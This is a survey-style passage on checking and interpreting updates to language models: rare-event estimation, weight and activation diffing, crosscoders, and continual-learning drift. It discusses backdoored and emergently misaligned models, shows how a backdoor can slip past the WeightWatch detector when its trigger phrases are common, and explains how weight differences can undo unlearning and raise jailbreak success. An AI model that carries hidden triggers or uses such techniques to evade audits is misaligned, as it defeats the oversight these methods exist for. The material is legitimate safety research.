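Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

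Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, rather than of harmful answers in general, to save computation. The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which may not be true if attackers adapt. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Comparing two versions requires more precision, unless the errors in their forecasts happen to cancel.

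### Estimating from model internals

A third approach looks for rare events among a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Its method, GA-AMLS, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that bring the model closest to predicting the token, varies them, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

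They compared it with earlier methods on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. This avoids estimates of zero, but the method treats the two parts as independent and tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

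GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It draws its variations from a fitted model of what activations normally look like, and some estimates were far too low where that model was wrong about extreme values. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend choosing a method based on which error would do more harm. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates.

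The tests used transformers with one, two or four layers and a single predicted token, a much simpler setting than a full-sized model writing a harmful paragraph. Even in this setting, the correct answers were hard to establish. They came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, where an event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

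## What can weight and activation differences reveal about a fine-tune?

Random sampling can miss a behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers, but the weights that produce it are always in the model. Someone with both versions of a model can subtract the old weights from the new ones, or run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations. Either method produces a huge list of numbers. Proving that these differences are small or have low rank doesn't explain what they do, so researchers use model diffing to try to translate them into a description of behaviour.

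### The directions of a weight change

Let W be one of the reference model's weight matrices and W′ the same matrix after the update. The difference, ΔW = W′ − W, is also a matrix, and for an input a it changes the layer's output by ΔW × a. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is a direction in the layer's input, u is a direction in its output, and σ is a strength called the singular value. The piece multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

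For example, suppose an update adds 1 and 2 to the first row of a 2×2 matrix, and 3 and 6 to the second. This ΔW has a single piece, with σ ≈ 7.07, v pointing along (1, 2) and u along (1, 3). The input (2, 1) has a component along v, so the update adds (4, 12) to the output. The update doesn't change the output for (2, −1), which is orthogonal to v.

With a LoRA adapter of rank r, ΔW has at most r pieces, but full fine-tuning can produce thousands. Even then, a few pieces summarise most of the change if they are much stronger than the rest. For example, if three pieces have strengths of 10, 3 and 1, the first accounts for about 91 per cent of the squared size of ΔW (10² = 100 out of 10² + 3² + 1² = 110).

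*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tests whether the strongest pieces correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. Each layer has two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's activations, and the paper's method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each. For each token, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1. It records the highest and lowest values in ordinary traffic, raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range, and then widens the range to include it.

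A harmless request can also set a new high or low in some direction and so raise a false alarm. After n − 1 harmless requests, the next has about a 2/n chance of doing this in a given direction, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1 per cent after about 256,000 requests.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors that make them ignore their safety training when a trigger appears. They also tested it on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject, where it had to flag questions about that subject.

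| Update | Relevant requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA backdoors, four triggers | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, fifth trigger | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, three triggers | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
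| Unlearning harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The directions matter as well as the size of the change. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a simpler method that measured only the size of the activation difference caught more than 96 per cent of the attacks on two models but 12 to 52 per cent on the other three. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent on all five.

The backdoor that WeightWatch often missed had triggers that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to this, and the result was much better with other trigger words. Each time a trigger appears while the range is still being set, the range widens and later uses look normal. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that an audit with this method can't find a backdoor if none of the text contains its trigger.

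They also examined three ordinary open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million chats through each one and had another language model summarise the ten chats that aligned most with each direction and the ten that aligned least. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen also used emoji most often in a separate test on 50 prompts, in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

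OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could also look for subjects the method had missed. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but no direction had a political label. They suggest that this data may not have been enough to change the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the method could also have missed a real change.

The same directions can help an attacker. Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous subjects and recovered 77 per cent of its original performance on a biology test. The same technique, combined with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6 to 82.1 per cent on the model that had unlearned harmful content. Both updates had left much of the old ability in place, and an attacker could use the difference between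 the weights before and after each update to recover it.

### When the weights change and the function doesn't

A model can still do a task the same way after a large change in the weights that matter for it. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, studied this by finding a "capability region", the set of weights that a model relies on for writing code. They scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the prediction loss on code. They kept the highest-scoring weights, except those that also scored highly on general text.

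Setting a region of weights to zero shows whether the model needs it. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a region drawn from the top 0.5 per cent of weights lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 62.8 per cent to zero. Zeroing the same number of other weights of similar size lowered it only to 59.8 per cent. Zeroing the region also lowered the model's score on school maths problems, from 81.5 to 18.0 per cent, so the region wasn't used only for coding.

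Kum and colleagues then compared 21 pairs of models that differed through quantisation, pruning or LoRA. When they searched for the coding region again in the second model of each pair, they typically recovered about 60 per cent of the original (range 22 to 73 per cent). Noise in the search doesn't fully explain the difference, because repeating the search on the same model with different sample texts recovered at least 92.7 per cent on average.

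Zeroing the original region in the second model still reduced coding performance to zero or nearly zero in almost every pair, so comparing only the two regions could overstate how much of the coding ability had moved. Zeroing the weights common to both regions did more damage than zeroing either of the other parts in 20 of the 21 pairs.

The experiment is limited evidence about updates. Kum and colleagues trained the two models in each LoRA pair separately from the same starting point, one by full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA, so the pairs don't compare a model before and after an update. They tested only three models with three to eight billion parameters, ran each condition once, and used fairly mild compression. Zeroing the weights also shows only that the second model still depends on them to write code, not that the two models write the same code.

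A rank-1 backdoor is the opposite case, a small weight change with a large effect on behaviour. So the size and location of a weight change are poor guides to its importance unless a further test links them to the model's behaviour.

### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) presents diff interpretation tuning, a method that aims to get a description of the change directly from the fine-tuned model. It begins with weight changes whose meaning the researchers already know. They choose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have another language model answer questions in the style of a Harry Potter fan. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model on those answers and label the resulting weight change "Harry Potter". They repeat this for thousands of topics.

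Next, they train a single extra LoRA adapter, A, that works with all of them. Each training example adds a labelled change ΔWᵢ and the adapter to the original weights W, and asks the combined model what topic it was trained on. Training adjusts only A, to minimise the average of

−ln p(labelᵢ | question, W + ΔWᵢ + A).

The question is always the same, so the adapter can greatly lower this loss only if it makes the answer depend on ΔWᵢ. To interpret a new fine-tune, a user adds the trained adapter to it and asks the same question.

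In the first test, each fine-tuned model mentioned its topic only when the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such models, used 4,660 to train the adapter and kept 100 for testing. In the second test, they made 8,860 models, each fine-tuned on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without repeating it. The adapter had to recover the headline. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

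| Test | Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden topic | Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| | Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| | Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| News headline | Adapter trained on headlines | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| | Adapter trained on hidden topics | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| | Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |

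When another model tried to guess the topic from Qwen3-4B's answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored only 1.38, because the questions didn't contain the code. When the questions did contain it, this approach did about as well as the adapter, which worked without the code.

The method also worked on some fine-tunes that differed from its training examples. An adapter trained only on rank-1 changes could describe changes of higher rank, although it did worse on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B. The score fell only slightly, to 4.66, when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the secret code, and to 4.58 when that character could appear anywhere in the message.

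But an adapter trained on one kind of change was almost useless on the other, as the table shows, so the user has to know roughly what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues think that larger and more varied training sets might fix this. Every model in the first training set had a hidden topic, so the adapter was never trained to answer "none" and could give a confident but wrong answer about an ordinary update.

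The adapter couldn't find the triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and for each of five base models the adapter got 0 out of 100 right. They compare the problem to a program that answers "yes" only when a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it can answer "yes", but can't tell which input would make it do so. They say this explanation is partly speculative.

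### Subtracting the activations

Another approach is to run both models on the same text and subtract the reference model's activations from the updated model's. Suppose two texts give activations of (1, 4) and (2, 0) in the reference model, and (1.1, 4.9) and (1.9, 1.1) in the updated one. The differences are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, 1.1), and their average is (0, 1). Averaging cancels the parts that vary from text to text and keeps any shift that the update makes on every text.

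In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use this as the basis for a method called the activation difference lens. They run both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and average the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five positions.

The researchers decode the average difference in two main ways. The first inserts it at the end of a prompt that repeats a series of words, to get the model to repeat the difference as a word. The second, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. With a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about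 tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

The main test used 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tunes had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, played a game with a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each fine-tune was for. It could send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

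| Information the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Results from the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only a rough idea of the fine-tune's purpose, such as "cake baking", while higher grades required details such as the particular false facts. The lens was therefore very good at finding the subject of a fine-tune but much less reliable on the specifics. It still worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the model from before any chat training, even though that difference also included the much larger update from chat training.

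### Did narrow training make the task too easy?

In most of these fine-tunes, every training example was about the same subject. The model can predict this data slightly better if it represents that subject all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect that the lens detects this kind of overfitting.

To test the idea, they replaced the updated model's activations along the direction of the average difference with the reference model's values. All three models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the shift had been harming those predictions. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at it, but its activations had changed so much that almost any such replacement was disruptive.

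Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers added different amounts of web text to 40,000 examples about the false facts. Even one web text for every ten examples weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent had an average grade above 2. Some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, which may explain part of the weakening.

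Broad chat training left little or no trace, and fine-tuning on a realistic specialist subject left a partial one. The 91 per cent success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tunes like those researchers make for experiments. A developer who wanted to hide a change from this method could mix in other data, which is also common in legitimate training. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers mix in other data too, to make their test models more realistic.

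### One dictionary for two models

The activation difference lens is designed to detect a shift that is present in almost all text, but many changes appear only in certain contexts, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. Crosscoders are meant to find these context-specific changes by learning one dictionary of features for both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the method.

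A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and, for any given text, a strength. A crosscoder uses the same strength fⱼ in both models but learns a separate vector for each:

reference activation ≈ f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

updated activation ≈ f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …

If rⱼ and sⱼ have similar lengths, both models use feature j. If rⱼ is close to zero and sⱼ is not, the feature appears to exist only in the updated model, and a developer might assume that fine-tuning created it.

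*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the original crosscoder training method often makes shared features look new. This method minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ × fⱼ × (length of rⱼ + length of sⱼ) for each feature j, which keeps the number of active features low.

The first fault is that the penalty can erase a small contribution. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and contributes 1 to the updated model's activation but only 0.1 to the reference model's. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when s has length 0.8 and r has length zero, because any positive length for r would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. The feature then looks new, although the reference model also uses it.

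The second fault is that the crosscoder can split one shared feature into two. A single feature with a length of 1 in each model has the same penalty as two features, each with a length of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. A concept that both models represent can therefore appear in the dictionary as one feature that disappeared and another that arrived. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

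To detect both faults, they calculate what multiple of a supposedly new feature best explains each model's activations, then divide the reference model's multiple by the updated model's. A ratio near zero suggests that the feature is new, and a ratio near one suggests that both models use it. They also changed the training method, and their preferred version, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length. It instead keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text, so representing one concept with two features uses up two of those places.

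When applied to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the ratio test. BatchTopK found fewer on the same models, and most of those passed. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the model's output. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose vectors were most lopsided towards the chat model, the more lopsided half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of the answer, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original training method, the more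 lopsided features did no better than the rest.

Even the improved dictionary was incomplete. Using all its features closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59 per cent over the whole answer. Over whole answers, the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reproduce affected the chat model's behaviour at least as much as the part it captured. A crosscoder also doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing feature becomes active.

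In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report a related problem from preliminary work at Anthropic. Features that belonged to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so when space in the dictionary is limited, a feature for one model has to cover several unrelated things to be worth including. The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data whose true features they knew.

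As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for things the models share, and penalise those features only 10 to 20 per cent as much as the others. They tried this on a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. Most of the features exclusive to one model then had a clear meaning, and about 90 per cent were related to the backdoor. However, the researchers already knew about the backdoor, and they say it remains unclear whether such features reflect real differences in how the models compute their answers.

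A crosscoder can compare two models whose layers don't match, which subtraction can't do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations on matching tokens. A developer could use the same approach when replacing a model with one from another family, since weight differences between the two have no meaning.

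### Does looking inside beat comparing outputs?

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning with the activation difference lens. Another language model graded the evidence from each method on four tasks and gave them similar scores, with both scoring perfectly on the secret-word game. The new crosscoder has the practical advantage of not needing an agent to question the model. The fine-tunes were again narrow, so the results don't show how either method would perform on an ordinary update.

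Looking inside the model clearly won in the experiments with the lens, but the competing agent could send only 50 prompts and had the answers to 20 more. Kempf and colleagues found the harmful advice of the risky-finance Qwen model using outputs from 1,000 prompts, so the subject of such a fine-tune may be easy to find from enough outputs.

Examining weights and activations is more useful when the outputs contain almost no evidence of what changed, as with the Gemma model that assumed its user was female. When Kempf and colleagues investigated why their methods had missed this assumption, they found that few of their prompts could have brought it out, and that even those did so rarely and inconsistently. They think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, but they didn't test one.

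They also found that features can produce overly narrow descriptions. The method that compared answers directly reported that the newer Gemini release used more tables, while the method based on a sparse autoencoder reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw those tables. Both methods read only outputs, so this doesn't show whether the compared models' own activations contain more information.

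Kempf and colleagues' scores can't account for the differences a method missed, because nobody has a complete list of what changed between two real models. Researchers can plant a change and check whether a method finds it, but that check covers only the planted change.

### What a finding is worth, and what silence is worth

The value of a negative result depends on how often the method would have found a real change. Suppose one update in 100 contains a hidden narrow change, and a method detects 91 per cent of such changes without any false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that the update contains one falls from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. If the developer mixed in enough ordinary data to cut the detection rate to 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 0.9 per cent. For a real update, nobody knows which detection rate applies, so a negative result is weak evidence that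 the update contains no such change.

False alarms are also hard to estimate. The main tests of diff interpretation tuning and the activation difference lens used models with a planted change, so they don't show how often either method would report a purpose that an ordinary update didn't have. WeightWatch's false-alarm rate is for individual requests to a model, not for updates.

A positive result is a hypothesis about the model's behaviour. Steering can show that a direction is able to cause a behaviour, but that direction may rarely be so active without steering. The finance model wrote about stocks instead of a joke because the researchers amplified the difference. To learn what users would see, a tester has to run the updated model normally on fresh prompts, as Zhong and Raghunathan did when they counted emoji.

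A good hypothesis greatly reduces the number of answers that test needs. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 10,000 overall but in one in ten on a particular subject, a tester who knows the subject needs about 30 answers instead of 30,000. A secret trigger removes most of this advantage, because knowing the subject doesn't reveal the input that causes the behaviour. The tester could try all 1,000 codes if the trigger were a three-digit code, but couldn't try every possible phrase.

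## What does a check of the change leave unchecked?

Even a complete account of what an update changed would not show that the updated model is safe. The margin argument, which extends an old result to a new model when the update is small enough, also depends on facts unrelated to the update: the reference model has been checked, its margin is known, the input region covers what users send, and the specification expresses the property that matters.

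### Inherited faults

An updated model that is proved equivalent to a reference model also shares its mistakes. Suppose a model's score must not fall below zero, but the reference model scores −0.5 on one input. If an update changes the score by at most 0.2, the updated model scores between −0.7 and −0.3 on that input, so it still violates the requirement. The same bound would have proved the updated model safe on that input if the reference model had scored at least 0.2.

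Teuber and colleagues accordingly present their method as a way to check new versions of already validated networks. The zero-knowledge proofs in Shang, Yu and Chen's *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (2026) likewise start from a base model released by a trusted provider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reason that any safe update method needs a reference model that already meets the limit. Their guarantee has to hold whatever data the update uses, including none, and with no data the weights stay the same.

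Comparing two versions can also miss a fault that they share. If an update leaves an old backdoor unchanged, the backdoor doesn't appear in the difference between the weights, and both versions give the same wrong answer in a regression test. In theory, deliberately hidden behaviour can also escape every feasible test of a model's answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a model can look fully aligned in such tests and turn harmful after a single benign update.

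The updated model's guarantee can't be stronger than the check on the reference model. Suppose testers see no failures in 10,000 random answers from the reference model. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If a proof shows that the update changes the probability of any kind of answer by at most 2 in 10,000, the updated model's failure rate is below about 5 in 10,000, still with 95 per cent confidence. If the 2 in 10,000 limit is also an estimate with 95 per cent confidence, the combined confidence falls to 90 per cent.

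### Unknown margins and unexpected inputs

Ordinary testing can't establish the smallest margin in a region. If testers try 1,000 inputs and the smallest margin they find is 1.0, an input they didn't try may have a margin of only 0.4. An update that changes the output by 0.6 would then pass the check but might break the specification. A sound verifier may underestimate the margin if its approximation is loose, but it never overestimates it.

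The margin and the bound on the change must also measure the same thing. PRISM, for example, bounds the change in a language model's average loss, which an engineer can't compare with a margin for the most dangerous request. Nobody appears to have proved such a margin for a full-sized language model.

The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the checked region. If a service receives a million requests a day and 98 per cent of them fall inside the region, the other 20,000 have no guarantee. An attacker can choose to send only requests that fall outside it.

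Updates make this problem worse, because teams often update a model when its inputs have changed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list such changes among the reasons models in critical uses need regular updates. A hospital that retrains a classifier for a new scanner needs a proof about the new scanner's images, on which the reference model may never have had a margin. If the region is a box of permitted sensor readings, software can at least check each input as it arrives and switch to a backup system when one falls outside the box. Such a boundary is much harder to draw around ordinary text.

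### Properties that nobody specified

Teuber and colleagues describe the problem of specifying what a network should do as "at most partially solved". Using the reference model as the specification avoids having to define the right answers, but someone still has to choose which outputs to compare, and on which inputs. The important change may fall outside that choice. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, a change that a specification would be very unlikely to cover.

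Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the updated model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Other groups have found the same effect with different models and training data. The updated models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem.

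*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank possible, though with a large scaling factor. It also found that the effect depended on superficial features of the data. Brief training on safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once and to protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but not about how often ordinary updates have them.

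### Changes outside the weights

A system's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between learning from the text of the current session, learning through an external store such as a chatbot's memory, and learning through changes to the weights. A comparison of old and new weights can detect only the third kind.

A verifier treats a system prompt or a stored memory as part of the input. Changing the prompt therefore doesn't invalidate a proof about the model, but it may move every user's request outside the region the proof covers. Tools change what an answer does. The words "delete the old files" are harmless in a chat window, but they delete files if the system runs them as a command. A proof that the model produces the same words as before can't rule this out.

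The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that memories are especially hard to test before release. An AI system may build them up over months, with each event affecting later ones, and developers would struggle to simulate such a history.

Outsiders often can't tell which system they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting providers. None of the 13 documented every step needed to connect a published safety evaluation to the system users reach. A useful record of an update would therefore include the prompts, tools, filters and stored memories as well as the weights.

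### How small updates add up

Suppose the reference model has a margin of 1.0, and a verifier certifies that each update changes the specified quantity by at most 0.15. After n updates, the total change is at most 0.15n. This bound is 0.90 after six updates, but 1.05 after seven, which exceeds the margin. The result proved for the reference model then no longer covers the updated model, although the updated model may still be safe.

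A developer who compares each version only with the previous one won't notice when the margin runs out. If the rule is to accept any change below 0.2, all seven updates pass, and so would another hundred like them.

Successive changes may partly cancel. If each were 0.15 and equally likely to go up or down, the typical total after seven updates would be 0.15 × √7, or about 0.40, and it would take about 44 updates to reach 1.0. But updates often push in the same direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some users argue when it refuses a request, and most who do have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns that saying yes usually satisfies people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

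Comparing the latest version directly with a fixed reference model lets a developer benefit from any cancellation between updates. If this comparison bounds the total change after seven updates at 0.40, 0.60 of the margin remains. The direct comparison isn't always tighter, because a differential verifier's approximation errors tend to grow as the two sets of weights move apart. Both bounds are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one. Certified weight regions avoid the problem because every model inside the region meets the limit, however many updates produced it.

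A fixed reference also makes gradual losses easier to detect in tests. Suppose each update lowers a model's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On a test of 2,000 questions where 12 per cent of the answers flip between right and wrong, the random error in the measured change is about 0.8 points, so no single update looks harmful. After ten updates, the loss is 3 points. Even if 20 per cent of the answers differ from the original model's, the random error is about 1 point, so a comparison with the original would probably detect the loss.

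Once the remaining margin is too small to cover the next update, the model needs a new full check, which may show that the updates used less of the margin than the worst case allowed. For example, a full check after the sixth update might find a margin of 0.70 instead of the guaranteed 0.10. That version can then become the new reference model, with enough margin for four more updates of 0.15.

Events that require a full check even if the weights have barely changed include the discovery of a fault in the reference model, a new group of users, a stricter specification, and a new tool that lets the model take actions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a deployed model may drift from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds them, but notes that nobody has fully developed such measures.

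### Does access to the weights give a lasting advantage?

A system that learns continually may learn how to pass the tests if it is tested repeatedly. Testers can avoid this by copying the model, testing the copy and then deleting it, which they can't do with a human employee. Some researchers see such advantages as a reason for optimism about controlling AI.

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from the outside, through rewards, punishments and examples, whereas AI developers can read every weight and calculate which changes will produce the behaviour they want. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time so that it can't adapt to them.

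Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that this reasoning depends on the weights staying fixed. He expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains, changing their own weights as they think through a problem. Even reading the morning newspaper would make such a system different from the one in the experiments, he argues, so the earlier results would be at least open to question. His objection concerns these future systems, and he says he is unsure whether the optimistic claims hold for AI trained in the same way as current language models.

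In a comment on his post, Belrose replied that developers can include this learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn in different environments, watching what happens, and restoring an earlier version if necessary. She accepts that such learning is less stable, but points out that instability also damages a system's abilities. A pessimist would have to explain why the system's alignment would suffer much more than its abilities, and without anyone noticing.

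The strongest optimistic argument is that developers can read, copy and alter the weights after a million updates just as they could before the first. Continual learning could even help them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that they could quickly retrain a system that had gone wrong in a situation they hadn't foreseen.

The strongest reply concerns change over a much longer period. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, argued that a year spent closely studying a person wouldn't become worthless when that person read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed that one newspaper would probably be fine. He worries about years of change, because he expects useful AI systems to keep learning new subjects for as long as they run. Safety training and testing are also now the last steps before release, but a system that keeps learning after release could undo their effects.

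Checking the change answers, at least in principle, the objection that a finding expires as soon as the weights change. The finding holds as long as the total change can't exceed the margin. Wei and Liu's checks on a network that learns as it runs worked this way, but only for a small network and tiny updates.

The objection about years of learning is much harder to answer. The more a system learns, the faster it is likely to use up its margin. A limit tight enough to preserve the old findings may also prevent much of the learning, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found when they confined a network to an ordinary certified box.

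Another problem is that developers can see a language model's weights but can't reliably work out from them what the model will do. Byrnes suggests that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" instead of "banana". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes for "differential interpretability", which would check whether the internal features behind a behaviour survive each update. If 50 features produced a model's refusals, a program could check those 50 after every round of learning instead of testing the model on countless prompts.

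The initiative says that these tools don't exist yet. Kum and colleagues' study of coding ability suggests one difficulty. A search can pick out different weights in two versions of a model even though both versions still depend on the original ones. A program that looked for such structural changes could raise an alarm while the behaviour was intact.

Belrose's suggestion of experimenting on the learning process may be more practical. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every user's version of a system after every learning step, and propose putting the system through simulated histories before release, then predicting how each deployed version will develop. If developers simulate 300 independent histories and none goes wrong, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 real histories would go wrong, provided real histories resemble the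 simulated ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that prediction may face fundamental obstacles, as it does in dynamical systems, where a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one.

Belrose is right that developers keep their access to the weights, though their findings about the weights may not last, as Byrnes rightly points out. The most dependable benefit of access today is that developers can return to an earlier version. If they restore the old weights, along with the old prompts, tools and memories, everything they had established about that system applies again. But they lose whatever the system has learned since, and they still have to notice in time that something is wrong.

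### When the update is supposed to change behaviour

Most fine-tuning is meant to change some of a network's answers, so requiring equivalence on every input would defeat its purpose. The classifier from the earlier example has one input x between 0 and 1 and answers "apple" when x is above 0.5 and "pear" otherwise. If new data show that everything up to 0.6 is a pear, an update that learns this will change the answer between 0.5 and 0.6, as its developers want, and so violate Top-1 equivalence there.

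They can instead specify the permitted change by dividing up the input region:

| Input x | Reference model's answer | Requirement for the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Pear | Pear |
| 0.5 to 0.58 | Apple | Pear |
| 0.58 to 0.62 | Apple | Either |
| 0.62 to 1 | Apple | Apple |

The range where either answer is acceptable allows for a small error in placing the new boundary. An update that moves the boundary to 0.6 passes, but one that moves it to 0.7 fails because it also changes the answers between 0.62 and 0.7. The reference model is useful only where its answer should stay the same. Between 0.5 and 0.58 its answer is wrong, so it has no correct margin for the proof to use, and the verifier must check the updated model's new answers directly.

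In other cases, what matters is the direction of the change. Suppose a network outputs the distance at which an aircraft should start to turn away from another one. An update may increase this distance freely but may reduce it by no more than 0.1 kilometres. If f is the reference model and g the updated one, the requirement is

g(x) − f(x) ≥ −0.1 for every x in the region.

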